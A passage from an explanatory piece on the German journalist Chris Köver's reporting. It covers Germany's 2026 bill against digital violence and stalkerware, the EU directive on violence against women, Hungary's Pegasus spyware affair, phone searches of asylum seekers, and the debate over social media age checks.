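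The current justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, resumed the project, and the cabinet approved a bill on 7 October 2026. *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt* (Bundesregierung, 2026) states that the bill is meant to close gaps in criminal law. The next day, in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden*, Köver (2026) described Hubig's additions to earlier drafts: offences for fake accounts and for accessing videos of rapes, and a right to have criminal content deleted.

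The offence covering fake accounts may also help victims of violent partners, since counsellors report that some abusers set up profiles in the victim's name. A right to deletion is less helpful to someone whose partner is reading their phone. Köver noted that criticism of the bill continued. A week later, *Gesetz gegen digitale Gewalt* (2026), from the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin institute that researches digital society, concluded that the government had taken up demands from critics but that gaps in protection remained. The Lausitzer Rundschau's *Deepfakes, Vergewaltigung, Belästigung* reported that the government was preparing further measures. After cabinet approval, the bill needs a Bundestag vote to become law.

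Punishment also reaches only some abusers, since an earlier study of unreported crime suggests that victims report only about five per cent of partner violence to the police. The survey of counsellors came with a demand for technical support centres attached to shelters, because counsellors can't keep up with every app and device. Berlin, Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have such centres. The people who run the Berlin centre conducted the survey, so they were partly recommending their own work, but a woman who needs to know tonight whether her phone is safe will get more help from a technician than from a new criminal offence.

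In March 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive on violence against women and domestic violence. Köver reported on the proposal, which *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver* describes as an ambitious plan covering nude pictures shared without consent, deepfakes and stalkerware. The EU adopted the directive in May 2024. It requires member states to punish cyberstalking, including constant digital surveillance of a person without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, and gives them until June 2027 to change their laws. The offence is aimed at the person doing the surveillance, not at the companies that sell the apps or the media that advertise them.

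### Surveillance by states

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, does roughly what stalkerware does, but NSO sells it only to governments, and it can be installed without physical access to the phone. It gives access to calls, encrypted messages, locations and calendar entries. In 2021 journalists reported on a leaked list of possible targets, which included more than 300 Hungarian phone numbers. Journalists, lawyers and members of the president's security staff were on the list. The Hungarian news outlet Direkt36 proved that some of the phones had been hacked.

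In early 2022, Köver interviewed Áron Demeter, who coordinated Amnesty International's work in Hungary, for *Not surprising, but still shameful*. They discussed the findings of Hungary's data protection authority, which had examined more than a hundred cases and found nothing unlawful, on the grounds that the surveillance had served to avert a threat to national security. The authority suggested instead that unnamed "third parties" might have committed a crime by handling the list.

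Demeter focused on the law more than the spyware. Under a 1995 law, the secret service asked the justice minister for permission, and no one outside the government checked the reasons. The government could therefore define "national security" however it wanted, and a finding that the surveillance was legal showed only that the minister had signed. The European Court of Human Rights had objected to this system in 2016. Fidesz, the governing party, replied that a minister, unlike a judge, could see a security threat as a whole.

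A government can show a judge its evidence in confidence, even if ministers may know more about threats than judges do. The people known to have been hacked included journalists investigating corruption among politicians and businessmen close to the government, and in such cases a minister's broader view is part of the problem. After a year of the scandal, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, which represented seven of those affected, concluded in *The Hungarian Government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair* that surveillance in Hungary could breach fundamental rights and still comply with the letter of the law.

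Demeter was an interested party, since the authority's 55-page public report mentioned Amnesty more than 60 times and he had to expect an investigation against his organisation. Köver asked why Amnesty had not handed over the list. He answered that the Hungarian branch had never had it, that he had told the authority so in three letters, and that the London headquarters had since replied to the authority, though he did not know how. His answer is reasonable for the Hungarian branch, but it leaves open how far Amnesty as a whole cooperated.

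Köver also reported on less dramatic kinds of monitoring. During the pandemic, she wrote about an update to Germany's Corona-Warn-App that was to let people prove their vaccination when they bought a ticket. The feature was convenient, but it broke with the app's principle of anonymous use, and data protection advocates feared that tickets with names on them would outlast the pandemic.

Refugees have less power than most people to refuse such checks. Since 2017, German law has allowed the asylum authority to search the phones of applicants without a valid passport. Officials justify this by saying that the state has to know who people are and where they come from, and that a phone can support a true account as well as expose a false one. But in 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled, in the case of an Afghan woman, that the authority could not search a phone before considering less intrusive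 means. A missing passport can justify questions about someone's identity, but it is a weak reason to start by searching something as private as their phone.

The podcast series *Systemeinstellungen* ("system settings") was about people who come to the attention of the German authorities and how this affects their lives. Köver was one of four editors of the series, which won a Grimme Online Award, a major German prize for online journalism, in 2024. The *Databroker Files*, the site's award-winning reporting on the trade in location data, is a separate project associated with Meineck and Ingo Dachwitz. Köver's staff biography also lists the Rainer-Reichert-Preis, a prize for World Press Freedom Day, but not the work that won it.

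### Social media bans and age checks

By mid-2026, Germany was debating whether to ban children and teenagers from platforms such as YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, or at least from having their own accounts. Australia had already introduced a ban. In their June podcast, Köver, Meineck and Dachwitz focused on the age checks that any such ban would require. Platforms can't identify children without checking everyone, so adults would also have to prove their age.

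The case for a ban starts from complaints the three share. Platforms use addictive designs, collect far too much data, lack ways to report problems and do too little about violent content and terrorist propaganda. A ban would not depend on each company redesigning its product. It would also help parents who don't want their child on TikTok but don't want that child to be the only one in the class without it. Enforcing a minimum age requires age checks, since a child can type in any date of birth.

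Köver and her colleagues seriously doubted that strict age checks were the right answer. They pointed out that the same designs and data collection are dangerous for adults too, and discussed other ways to limit the power of technology companies. Stephan Dreyer, a German expert on media law, went further and warned that a ban would make the protection of minors worse. Changing the platforms is convincing as a long-term aim, since it would protect both teenagers and adults. It is less satisfying for parents whose child is 12 now, because rules for large platforms take years to have an effect.

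An age check that tells a platform only that a user is over 16 reveals far less about that person than one that requires a copy of their identity card. The planned European digital wallet, an app for official documents, could in principle provide such a limited proof. But in 2025 the digital-rights organisation epicenter.works warned that the European Commission was weakening the wallet's safeguards so much that people could no longer use it without revealing more data than necessary.
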